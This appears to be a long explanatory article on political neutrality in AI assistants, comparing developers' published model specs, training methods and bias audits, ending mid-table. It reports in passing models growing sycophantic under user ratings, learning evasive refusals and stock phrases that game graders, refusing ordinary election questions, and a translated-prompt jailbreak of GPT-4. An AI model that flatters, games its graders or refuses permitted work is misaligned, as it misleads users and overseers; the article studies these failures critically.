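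In his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Feeling informed doesn't show that they learned more, but AISI found that people learned as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. There is much less evidence about whether people who rely on an assistant in one election become less able to decide for themselves in the next, and the question remains open. Atkinson and Saproza calculated what would have happened if people had followed Gemini's advice, but nobody in their study received it. The Princeton audit measured answers rather than their effects on voters. Dependence is most concerning for people with little interest in politics, who have the most to gain from good advice and are probably the least likely to spot a bad recommendation.

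One solution is to have the chatbot explain the issues and use a transparent rule to match the voter with a party. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains statements and difficult terms in a Dutch voting tool, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. A general assistant could similarly ask the voter for her views, look up each party's published position, show the comparison issue by issue, and let her change how much each issue counts. It could still tell her which party matched best, but she would see why and could disagree.

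### Testing advocacy and advice

To test whether an assistant helps opposing sides equally, researchers would use paired prompts to request petitions, speeches and letters for each side of the same lawful disputes. People who support each cause would read the drafts for their own side and say whether they would sign or use them. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage would sign 80% of the petitions for it, while opponents would sign only 60% of the petitions against it. The 20-point gap suggests unequal help, but opponents may be harder to please. Researchers could check by having both groups also judge petitions by skilled human writers. They should count refusals as drafts that nobody would sign.

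To test advice, researchers would change the user's stated priorities and her apparent identity separately.

| What the testers change | What they keep the same | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Priorities and identity | It varies only at random, which gives a baseline |
| Identity, such as age, past vote or remembered conversations | Priorities | It varies no more than the baseline |
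| Priorities | Identity | It changes about as often as under a transparent rule |

With 500 sets of priorities, for example, asking again might change the top party in 25 cases, or 5%. If adding a political identity changed it in 60 cases, or 12%, the identity would account for about seven percentage points. Testers should also check whether the changes favoured the party that people with that identity usually support. Some personal facts, such as running a café, do bear on a user's priorities. If the assistant remembers such a fact from an earlier conversation, it should mention it and ask whether it matters here, so that the user can state the priority instead of the assistant inferring it.

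An assistant that recommended the same party to everyone would never change its recommendation based on a user's identity, so testers also need to measure how often its recommendations match the rule and how many times it recommends each party. The Dutch and German tests found problems in the party totals. A week later, the testers could ask participants to explain, without the assistant's help, why a party matched their views and how they could influence the issue they care about most. The testers should compare these answers with those of people who used the Wahl-O-Mat.

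## How are such norms written and trained into assistants?

A developer has to write its norms so that human judges and grading models can apply them to millions of answers, whereas a teacher who handles a dispute badly can correct herself in the next lesson without writing down the rule she broke. Several developers have published their norms, so anyone can compare them with the Beutelsbach principles.

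### From changing no minds to having no agenda

On 8 May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists default behaviours, including "assume an objective point of view" and "don't try to change anyone's mind", that apply unless the situation or an instruction calls for something else. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI's example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model may reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. It has already stated the scientific consensus by then, so it can decline to argue without hiding the fact.

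Like any zero-influence target, the rule still discouraged good arguments along with bad ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first draft, objects that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI's "objective" meant having no opinions and giving views attention according to their popularity. A reader replied that the model should instead separate factual claims from value judgements, and tell people what follows if they value one thing or another. That is better advice for the minimum-wage question than either default.

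OpenAI dropped the rule in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the new version as a defence of intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In a section called "Seek the truth together", OpenAI told the model not to have an agenda. Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), steering a user can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

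This list resembles the one from which Wehling took his phrase about independent judgement. It also changes the test from what happens to the user's opinion to what the model does. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, the model should now make the case for taxes. OpenAI marks the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation, although seventeen months earlier it had recommended almost the same sentence for the flat-earther.

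The rule forbids steering only in pursuit of the model's "own" agenda, which leaves a gap. A model that learned from its training text to mention cleaners' pay before café owners' costs has no agenda in the usual sense, but its answers are as one-sided as if it had one. A grader checking for an intention to steer would miss this. The list also doesn't limit how many claims a model makes, so it could give users a huge number of accurate ones without breaking any rule, as long as they covered both sides.

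### How the 2025 text treats a controversy

OpenAI told the model to answer factual questions from the evidence and to give context on moral questions without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that slavery is wrong. The first instruction follows the epistemic test for what counts as controversial, and this exception for fundamental rights is close to the political test.

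OpenAI says that on topics with several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". A belief that 45% of voters hold against the evidence deserves a lot of attention based on acceptance but very little based on evidential support. OpenAI doesn't explain how to combine the two measures, so graders have to decide, probably unaware that philosophers have debated the question since the 1970s.

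The worked examples matter as much as the principles, since human judges and models learn from both. One example asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved answer gives a paragraph to each side, but most of the case for higher taxes appears in the model's own voice, including the claims that they "can generate significant revenue" and that governments can use this revenue to improve people's lives. The main objection begins with "Opponents suggest". A conservative reader could fairly complain that the answer treats the benefits of higher taxes as facts and the costs as opinions. The difference is small, and the paragraph supporting higher taxes also attributes a point to "some proponents", but a model can pick up this habit from examples even if the rule above them forbids it.

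If a user demands that the model pick a side, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and report that it landed on "YES". This reply is honest only if the model would report "NO" about as often.

How firmly a rule binds the model depends on its level of authority. OpenAI's 2025 text has five:

| Level | Who can change or override the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation, including OpenAI through a system message |
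| System | OpenAI, for example for a particular product or age group |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model |
| User | The user or that business, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | Either of them, even by implication |

The objective point of view is a user-level default, so an explicit instruction can override it but hints cannot. For example, a business can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model will then firmly oppose the policy when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Ofcom would expect a broadcaster to signpost a personal view, but the example includes no such label. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where the model must not let third parties' customisation introduce biases that undermine informed opinion. OpenAI also pledges in *Inside our approach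 to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use its own system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

"No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, the weakest level of instruction. OpenAI justifies the principle by arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising subject endorses the status quo, which is close to the complaint in the Frankfurt Declaration. But anything in the context that seems to call for caution can override a guideline.

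Some rules limit what users can request. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* covers the February 2025 rules by level, including one against targeted manipulation of political views. Under that rule, a user could request a speech for the general public, but not a message designed to exploit the fears of one group of voters.

### What governs contested politics now

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the old and new headings, counts this as the eighth version. "Seek the truth together" is no longer a main heading.

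The heading for the objectivity rule is gone, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes approaching questions objectively as one of the "stronger defaults" that remain. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. A voter who asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage should get one. If she only asks whether the wage should rise, she should get the case for and against, even if she has previously told the assistant that she belongs to a union.

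This is a clear rule for a problem that Princeton researchers measured in the same weeks. They found that ChatGPT's election answers moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was switched on. The model may not always follow the rule, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

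The new version also does more to meet the learner-interest principle. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under it, the model should strengthen users' ability to understand their situation, make judgements and act. If someone wants to learn a skill but also asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose. It must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. These rules would all help the minimum-wage voter, although the reported examples concern things like dessert orders rather than petitions.

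Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage under which a model should not privately decide what a user "really" wants and so substitute its judgement for theirs. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. It can raise those considerations, but must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This is the closest OpenAI's text comes to Wehling's idea of independent judgement. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, which is a serious fault in a document meant for training.

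In an earlier revision, in August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This should help with loaded political questions such as "why does the minimum wage destroy jobs?"

### Anthropic's traits and constitution

Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 as a list of principles. They came from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. In November 2025, Anthropic released *Measuring political bias in Claude* with a set of character traits that covers politics more specifically. It wrote the traits in the first person, as descriptions of the model it wanted.

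Under these traits, Claude prefers neutral terms to loaded ones, gives balanced information and avoids unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It is also willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise and endorse. That last condition is stricter than a requirement to give both sides, because an account of employers' worries fails if only a trade unionist would find it convincing. Testers can check such an account by asking employers.

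Another trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly" alter people's political views or serve as political advertising or propaganda. This protects a voter from being overwhelmed, but it conflicts with helping her to campaign, since even a petition is rhetoric meant to alter people's views. Whether Claude should write a café owner's leaflet against a higher minimum wage depends on what "unduly" means and whether a leaflet is an advertisement. A cautious grader could use this trait to reject the kind of help that the learner-interest principle requires.

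On 22 January 2026, Anthropic replaced the 2023 list with a text of about 23,000 words that gives reasons for its rules. The new constitution keeps the political defaults and lets businesses that build on Claude change some of them, for example to give students one-sided material for debate practice. Under the constitution, Claude may influence people through evidence and sound argument, and through emotional appeals only where they are accurate and relevant. Claude should also encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. One reason given is that a model talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. McAvoy's example of a school where every teacher wears the same badge illustrates the same concern.

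Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Reasons help when a case falls between two rules. A model given the reasons for holding back can distinguish writing a petition that a user requested from volunteering its own opinion. But an outsider can check whether a model follows a rule such as "don't volunteer an opinion" far more easily than whether it is disposed to be fair.

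### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published much less on politics. Google wants its Gemini app to present several viewpoints on contested political topics and not to take a side unless the user asks for a particular perspective. Google has also restricted Gemini's answers about elections since 2024, which is why Gemini refused every question in Weinmann and Allen's test.

In a short statement released with its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and attributed this to the text available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. "Both sides" fits poorly in countries with six parties in parliament, and Meta didn't explain in the announcement how Llama should handle settled facts.

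xAI publishes the instructions that its assistant Grok receives at the start of each conversation. It began doing so in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. By that July the instructions told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of partisan questions and to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased. They also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X. xAI removed that line, and later put most of the blame on other, outdated instructions that had slipped back in. Since a few sentences can change an assistant's politics overnight, a published specification is worth less if the instructions in use stay secret.

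### The published texts and the Beutelsbach principles

The table also includes the charter for Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions.

| Text | Prohibition on overwhelming | Controversy requirement | Learner-interest principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Bars manipulation, concealment and selective emphasis in pursuit of an agenda | Strongest arguments for each position, weighted by acceptance and evidence | Since October 2026, support for users' ability to understand, choose and act |
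| Anthropic's traits and constitution | Legitimate means of influence only; no rhetoric that unduly alters political views | Balanced information, and the best case for a position in its supporters' terms | Encouragement to think independently |
| Google's guidance for Gemini | No side taken by default | Several viewpoints on contested topics | Nothing specific |
| Meta's statement on Llama 4 | Nothing specific | Both sides of a contentious issue | Nothing specific |
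| xAI's instructions for Grok (July 2025) | Nothing specific | Sources from all sides of partisan questions | Nothing specific |
| Apertus charter | Protection of users' choice and independence | Openness about conflicts between values | Support for fair group decisions and human control |

Every developer in the table has some version of the controversy requirement. Of the three principles, it is the easiest to apply in an answer and the easiest to defend to an angry politician. The developers cover the learner-interest principle least well, and it was also the one German educators agreed on least. OpenAI and Anthropic want users to think and act for themselves, but neither requires its assistant to tell a voter who sets the minimum wage and when they will next review it.

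No developer has adopted Wehling's corrective function, in which a teacher gives extra emphasis to views unfamiliar to her pupils. To apply it, an assistant would have to guess which views a user has never met, and it could guess wrong from a postcode or a hobby. It would also give union members and café owners different answers to the same question, which OpenAI's rule against inferred perspectives seems to forbid.

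A milder version avoids the guesswork. When a user states a view, the assistant could offer to present the best argument made by people who start from different values, and the user could accept or decline. A user who never states a view would get the ordinary two-sided answer. OpenAI's ban on unwanted lectures would still permit a one-sentence offer.

The published texts also omit the Frankfurt Declaration's question about who is missing from a debate. OpenAI's emphasis on significant views from reliable sources will tend to favour groups that publish reports over those that rarely do, such as cleaners who don't belong to a union.

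### How training turns a principle into a habit

Suppose a developer adopts the principle "on a contested policy, give each side's strongest arguments and don't recommend a side". The developer collects thousands of political questions and has the model write several answers to each. For example, the model might write four answers to "Should the minimum wage rise?" The answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A grader then scores each answer on how well it follows the principle.

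| Answer | Score out of 10 | Difference from the average of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Argues only for a rise | 2 | −3.5 |
| Gives both cases and stops | 9 | +3.5 |
| Calls the issue complex and declines | 4 | −1.5 |
| Gives both cases, then recommends a rise | 7 | +1.5 |

In one common method, the developer adjusts the model so that answers that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The fourth answer breaks half of the principle but still becomes more likely in this round, because most of the alternatives were worse. As two-sided answers become common, the average rises, and an answer like the fourth starts to lose ground because of its recommendation. The developer repeats this over many questions and rounds, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because training for the score alone can produce strange text that the grader rates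 highly.

Many developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict the judges' preferences. It gives every answer a number *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, judges should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores a point higher, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. The reward model then scores new answers far faster than people could.

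Such principles were at first written mainly for people. OpenAI (2024) intended the first draft of its Model Spec as guidelines for the researchers and data labellers who create examples for training from human feedback, but had not yet used it in that form. A post in the newsletter Interconnects, *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, compares the draft with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the judging. In that method, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, the model criticises its own answer in light of a principle, rewrites it, and trains on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits the principle better. These choices provide the preferences used in the final stage of training.

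A developer can also teach the model the text of the rules. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, a model receives the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning about them before it answers. A grader keeps the best examples, and the developer trains on these with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the rules. OpenAI applied this to safety rules. On the October 2026 version, Newsroom America reports only that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods and will share the results later.

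### Switzerland's charter for Apertus

Commercial developers publish their principles but rarely the prompts, grader instructions or data. Apertus is the fullest public example of the process. The Swiss technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data and methods.

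Apertus, a Swiss language model, has a Swiss AI Charter written by its developers. The charter's eleven articles cover the quality of responses, standards of knowledge and reasoning, respectful communication, preventing harm, conflicts between values, the limits of professional advice, collective decision-making, personal autonomy, long-term effects, human agency, and honesty about being an AI. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional and civic values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism, direct democracy and privacy.

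They also asked Swiss residents whether they agreed with the principles, and almost all did. This gives the charter some public backing of a kind that no company's text has. But few people anywhere would oppose respectful communication. A harder test would be to show residents two answers about the minimum wage, one stressing compromise and the other stressing the conflict, and ask which better follows the charter.

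For the final stage of training, the developers separated ideologically controversial prompts from the rest. An ordinary reward model scored answers to standard prompts, such as requests for help with code or a recipe, while a language model scored each answer to a controversial prompt against the charter. This separation is sensible because a general reward model is trained to predict which answers people like, and people may like an answer about immigration because they agree with it.

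The training method, quantile reward policy optimisation, then rates each score relative to other answers to the same prompt. An earlier version of the model writes several answers, and the developers calculate what share of them a given answer beats. A score of 6 would count as excellent for an answer on nuclear power that beats nine out of ten of the earlier answers, but as poor for an answer on school uniforms that beats only three out of ten. The model can therefore still learn from prompts on which every answer scores badly.

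However, Swiss consensus-building may not suit the controversy requirement. Switzerland's main parties share the government, and a grader that values consensus could favour an answer recommending a small rise phased in over several years. That compromise is itself a position, which both the union and the employers' federation might reject, whereas a Beutelsbach lesson would leave the dispute open. On the other hand, a charter rooted in direct democracy ought to serve the learner-interest principle well. Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures in 18 months can force a national vote on amending the constitution, and in 2014 about 76% of voters rejected a national minimum wage proposed in this way.

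The test results published with Apertus mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, cultural knowledge and safety, so they cannot show whether the charter made the model's political answers fairer. To test that, the developers would need to train two copies of the model, one with the charter grader and one without, and have Swiss readers from several parties compare the answers. Another university could run this experiment because the materials are public.

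### When the grader leans

A model that grades answers against a written principle applies its own interpretation of that principle. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank answers by how well they followed the Model Spec and compared its rankings with those of members of the public. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the principle of objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, including political content and criticism of conspiracy theories, which is some of the material where a neutrality norm matters most. These disagreements don't prove that the grader was wrong, since the public's rankings could be the slanted ones, and the 80% average doesn't show which way the two differed.

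The direction of a grader's errors matters more than their frequency. If a grader makes random mistakes on a fifth of its comparisons, training is slower but produces roughly the right result, because the mistakes cancel out. But the model will learn a political preference if the grader favors the left-leaning answer in a small but consistent share of close cases. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on factual datasets leaned left in this way, although they weren't trained to judge politics.

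Human graders don't solve the problem. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' survey answers with those of Americans. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than similar models without that training did. These models are old and the pool of graders has changed, but graders' opinions still influence models in the same way. A developer can reduce the effect by recruiting graders from several parties, or by checking that the grading model gives equal scores to mirror-image answers to paired prompts.

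Judges also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after the model became overly flattering. OpenAI said this was partly because it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but the ratings helped override it. Ratings could weaken a rule on political neutrality in the same way, since users who enjoy hearing their own politics repeated are likely to give those answers a thumbs-up.

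### When the model learns to evade

If a principle is vague, the model may satisfy the grader with the least risky answer. Suppose the grader in the minimum-wage example treats declining as a safe way to be neutral and gives the refusal 8 points instead of 4. The average score rises to 6.5 and the refusal is 1.5 points above it, so training makes refusals more likely.

Bai and colleagues had seen this happen with harmful requests. Labellers for an earlier assistant had rewarded evasive replies, so it often said that it couldn't answer, without explaining why. The researchers then switched to written principles that called for engaging with the user. This helped, but with too much training the model began adding stock phrases, such as telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for. The political equivalent is "this is a complex issue with many perspectives", which can earn points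 for balance without naming any of them.

More detailed texts reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Three strong models acting as graders also agreed only moderately on whether the responses complied with OpenAI's text. Some read the same sentence as permission and others as a prohibition. The scenarios were designed to be hard, so they overstate how often graders would disagree about ordinary questions. But "should the minimum wage rise?" creates a similar conflict between fairness and helpfulness, since the user has asked for an answer.

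A developer can often fix a vague principle by adding worked examples, as long as the examples are difficult. OpenAI's 2025 text gives a plain yes as the approved answer to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", which does little to help a grader judge an answer about rent controls.

### Longer conversations and other languages

Graders can most easily judge a single question and answer, so a developer can end up training a model that is even-handed only in its first reply. In a 2024 study of how well models keep to their initial instructions, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation. Newer models follow their instructions for much longer. Political conversations add to the pressure to drift, however, because each round reveals more about what the user would like to hear. By the tenth message, a voter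 who has complained repeatedly about her employer may get a different account of the minimum wage from the one she got at first.

Languages cause a similar problem. Most of the graded answers may be in English, and habits learned in one language don't always carry over to another. Exler and colleagues' model, for example, was often neutral in German but never in English. Safety training provides clearer evidence. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with most of them, although it refused nearly all of the English versions. Developers have since worked on that gap, but a missing refusal is easier to notice than an argument left out of a political answer.

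Translating the principle isn't enough, because political disputes differ between countries. Danish unions, for example, oppose a statutory minimum wage, so a grader that expects them to want one will mark a correct answer as biased. A developer would need graders who know each country's politics, and would have to score whole conversations as well as first replies. Both cost more than scoring single answers in English. The grader of a ten-message conversation has ten times as much to read and has to remember what the assistant left out at the start.

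## Can compliance be measured?

A grader that scores answers during training can also score the finished model, and in late 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI published results of this kind. Academics have instead asked members of the public to judge answers, and a newspaper and a university have run their own audits. The results conflict, and in 2026 one audit found that OpenAI's model gave mostly left-leaning arguments while another found it the most neutral of six models.

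### Paired prompts

Anthropic tested each model with 1,350 paired prompts, for example a request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The pairs covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests got help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
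- **Opposing perspectives:** how often an answer acknowledged counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** how often the model declined to help.

For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treated the first four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time. All of these developers had released newer models by mid-2026, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because Anthropic released its prompts and grader instructions, so anyone can rerun the evaluation.

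In its comparison with other companies' models, Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions it uses on its website, which tell Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference, so they may explain part of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

The even-handedness score also doesn't show whether a model's failures fall mostly on one side. If 94% means that 94 pairs in 100 passed, about 80 of the 1,350 pairs failed. Forty failures on each side would suggest carelessness and 80 on one side would suggest a lean, but the score would be the same. A model can also pass by treating both sides equally badly, for example by writing two equally thin speeches about the minimum wage.

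The second measure has no obviously correct value, because caveats belong in an analysis but not in a petition. An average across nine kinds of task can't separate the unwanted caveats from the missing ones. Reporting the rate for each kind of task would be more informative, as would checking whether conservatives' petitions get more caveats than liberals' petitions.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers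 on five axes of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting her words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one legitimate perspective when the user hasn't asked for only one.
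- **Political refusals:** declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

The first two axes catch faults that paired prompts can miss. An assistant that sneers at every user's politics treats both sides alike.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's sample answers illustrating objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions made them less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. When they failed, they mostly stated opinions, covered one side more fully, or escalated.

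OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies are about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects, so the rate should be calculated over political replies alone. Zu found political content in 3.9% of conversations. If the same share of replies were political, 0.01% of all replies would be about one political reply in 390. An assistant that gives a billion replies a day could also give nearly 100,000 biased ones daily and stay under OpenAI's figure. The estimate counts only the bias the grader detects, so an answer that leaves out the café owner's costs may pass.

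OpenAI published a simplified version of the grader's instructions that omits the details of each axis, so outsiders would have to write their own version to repeat the test.

### Asking the public to judge

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide what counts as slanted. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

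In the study described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), readers compared anonymised answers head to head, producing 180,126 ratings. They perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the general direction of the slant, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a conservative grievance. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

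Readers can judge tone and emphasis, but they may not notice what an answer leaves out. They may also see bias in an accurate answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appeared biased because the facts on a contested issue favoured one side. A perceived-slant score can't distinguish an answer that favours the left from an accurate answer that the left likes.

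### Maximum equal approval

Stray measures approval on each side of an issue instead of slant. Let A(y) be the share of people on one side who approve of answer y, and B(y) the share on the other side. Maximum equal approval then picks

y* = the answer with the highest A(y), among answers for which A(y) = B(y).

Suppose the minimum-wage voter asks whether there should be another rise, and good studies agree that the last one caused hardly any job losses. Researchers test three answers on people who support another rise and people who oppose one.

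| Answer (invented figures) | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports the finding on jobs, then gives both sides' arguments | 80% | 50% |
| 2. Gives both sides' arguments and omits the finding | 66% | 64% |
| 3. Says that the issue is complex and people disagree | 60% | 60% |

Taken literally, the rule favors vague answers. The formula picks the third answer because it is the only one with exactly equal approval, even though both sides like the second answer better.

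Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use a better version. They first discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and from these they choose the one with the smallest gap between A and B. In the example, the third answer is discarded because the second does better with both sides. The gap is 30 points for the first answer and 2 for the second, so they would choose the second.

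The vague answer no longer wins, but the finding on jobs is also lost. Opponents of a rise have in effect vetoed a fact by disliking the answer that contains it. The result also depends on who supplies the candidate answers. If nobody writes the second answer, the vague third answer again beats the first, since opponents prefer it and its gap is zero.

Stray and colleagues would object that their definition covers disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect people to disapprove of misleading arguments, which should push answers towards accuracy, though they leave that to future research to establish. But they also argue that facts and values are deeply entangled in most controversies. If so, restricting the definition to disputes over values doesn't remove the veto.

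Researchers have tested the rule with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including the minimum wage. The questions came from Reddit and ranged from neutral to strongly charged. Participants stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Some answers were the ordinary responses of five models, and others came from GPT-5.4, which the researchers had told either to argue for one side or to write a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

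On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of the balanced answers averaged 0.68 on the more conservative side and 0.69 on the more liberal side. These answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 on the more conservative side and 0.72 on the more liberal side, so a short instruction removed nearly all of the lean. Answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama also got higher approval from the more liberal side. Grok's averages were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, but answers that nobody likes much can easily get equal approval. Grok's answers reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue, because other answers got higher approval.

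Participants rated answers that argued their own side at about 0.75, so most lost little when they got a balanced answer instead. The exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval dropped by 26%. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying there "are not two sides of this coin". Such a person marks an answer down for meeting the controversy requirement. But participants also criticised boilerplate, so real readers do penalise vagueness to some extent.

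The study supports conclusions about kinds of answer more than about single answers. Its 29,736 readings covered 1,600 answers, or about 19 readings per answer, divided between two sides. That is far too few to tell which of two similar answers to the same question should rank higher, and a developer would need to know that to train a model on the rule.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group above a certain size, which would be a quarter of the population if there were four sides. This works for large parties, but cleaners who belong to no union would never qualify. The Frankfurt Declaration identified the same gap in lessons that cover only established positions.

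### Two audits of 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

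The other audit, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), tested six models before Sweden's election of September 2026. The researchers, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting-advice tools, added ten statements of their own, and combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each request came in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each of the 148,302 resulting texts on a scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, or as a refusal.

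When the request was neutral, GPT wrote mostly neutral or mixed texts on 77 of the 107 issues, Gemini on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. Chalmers University of Technology's own announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes Grok as the exception because it deviated on migration, crime and gender.

| | Washington Post | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
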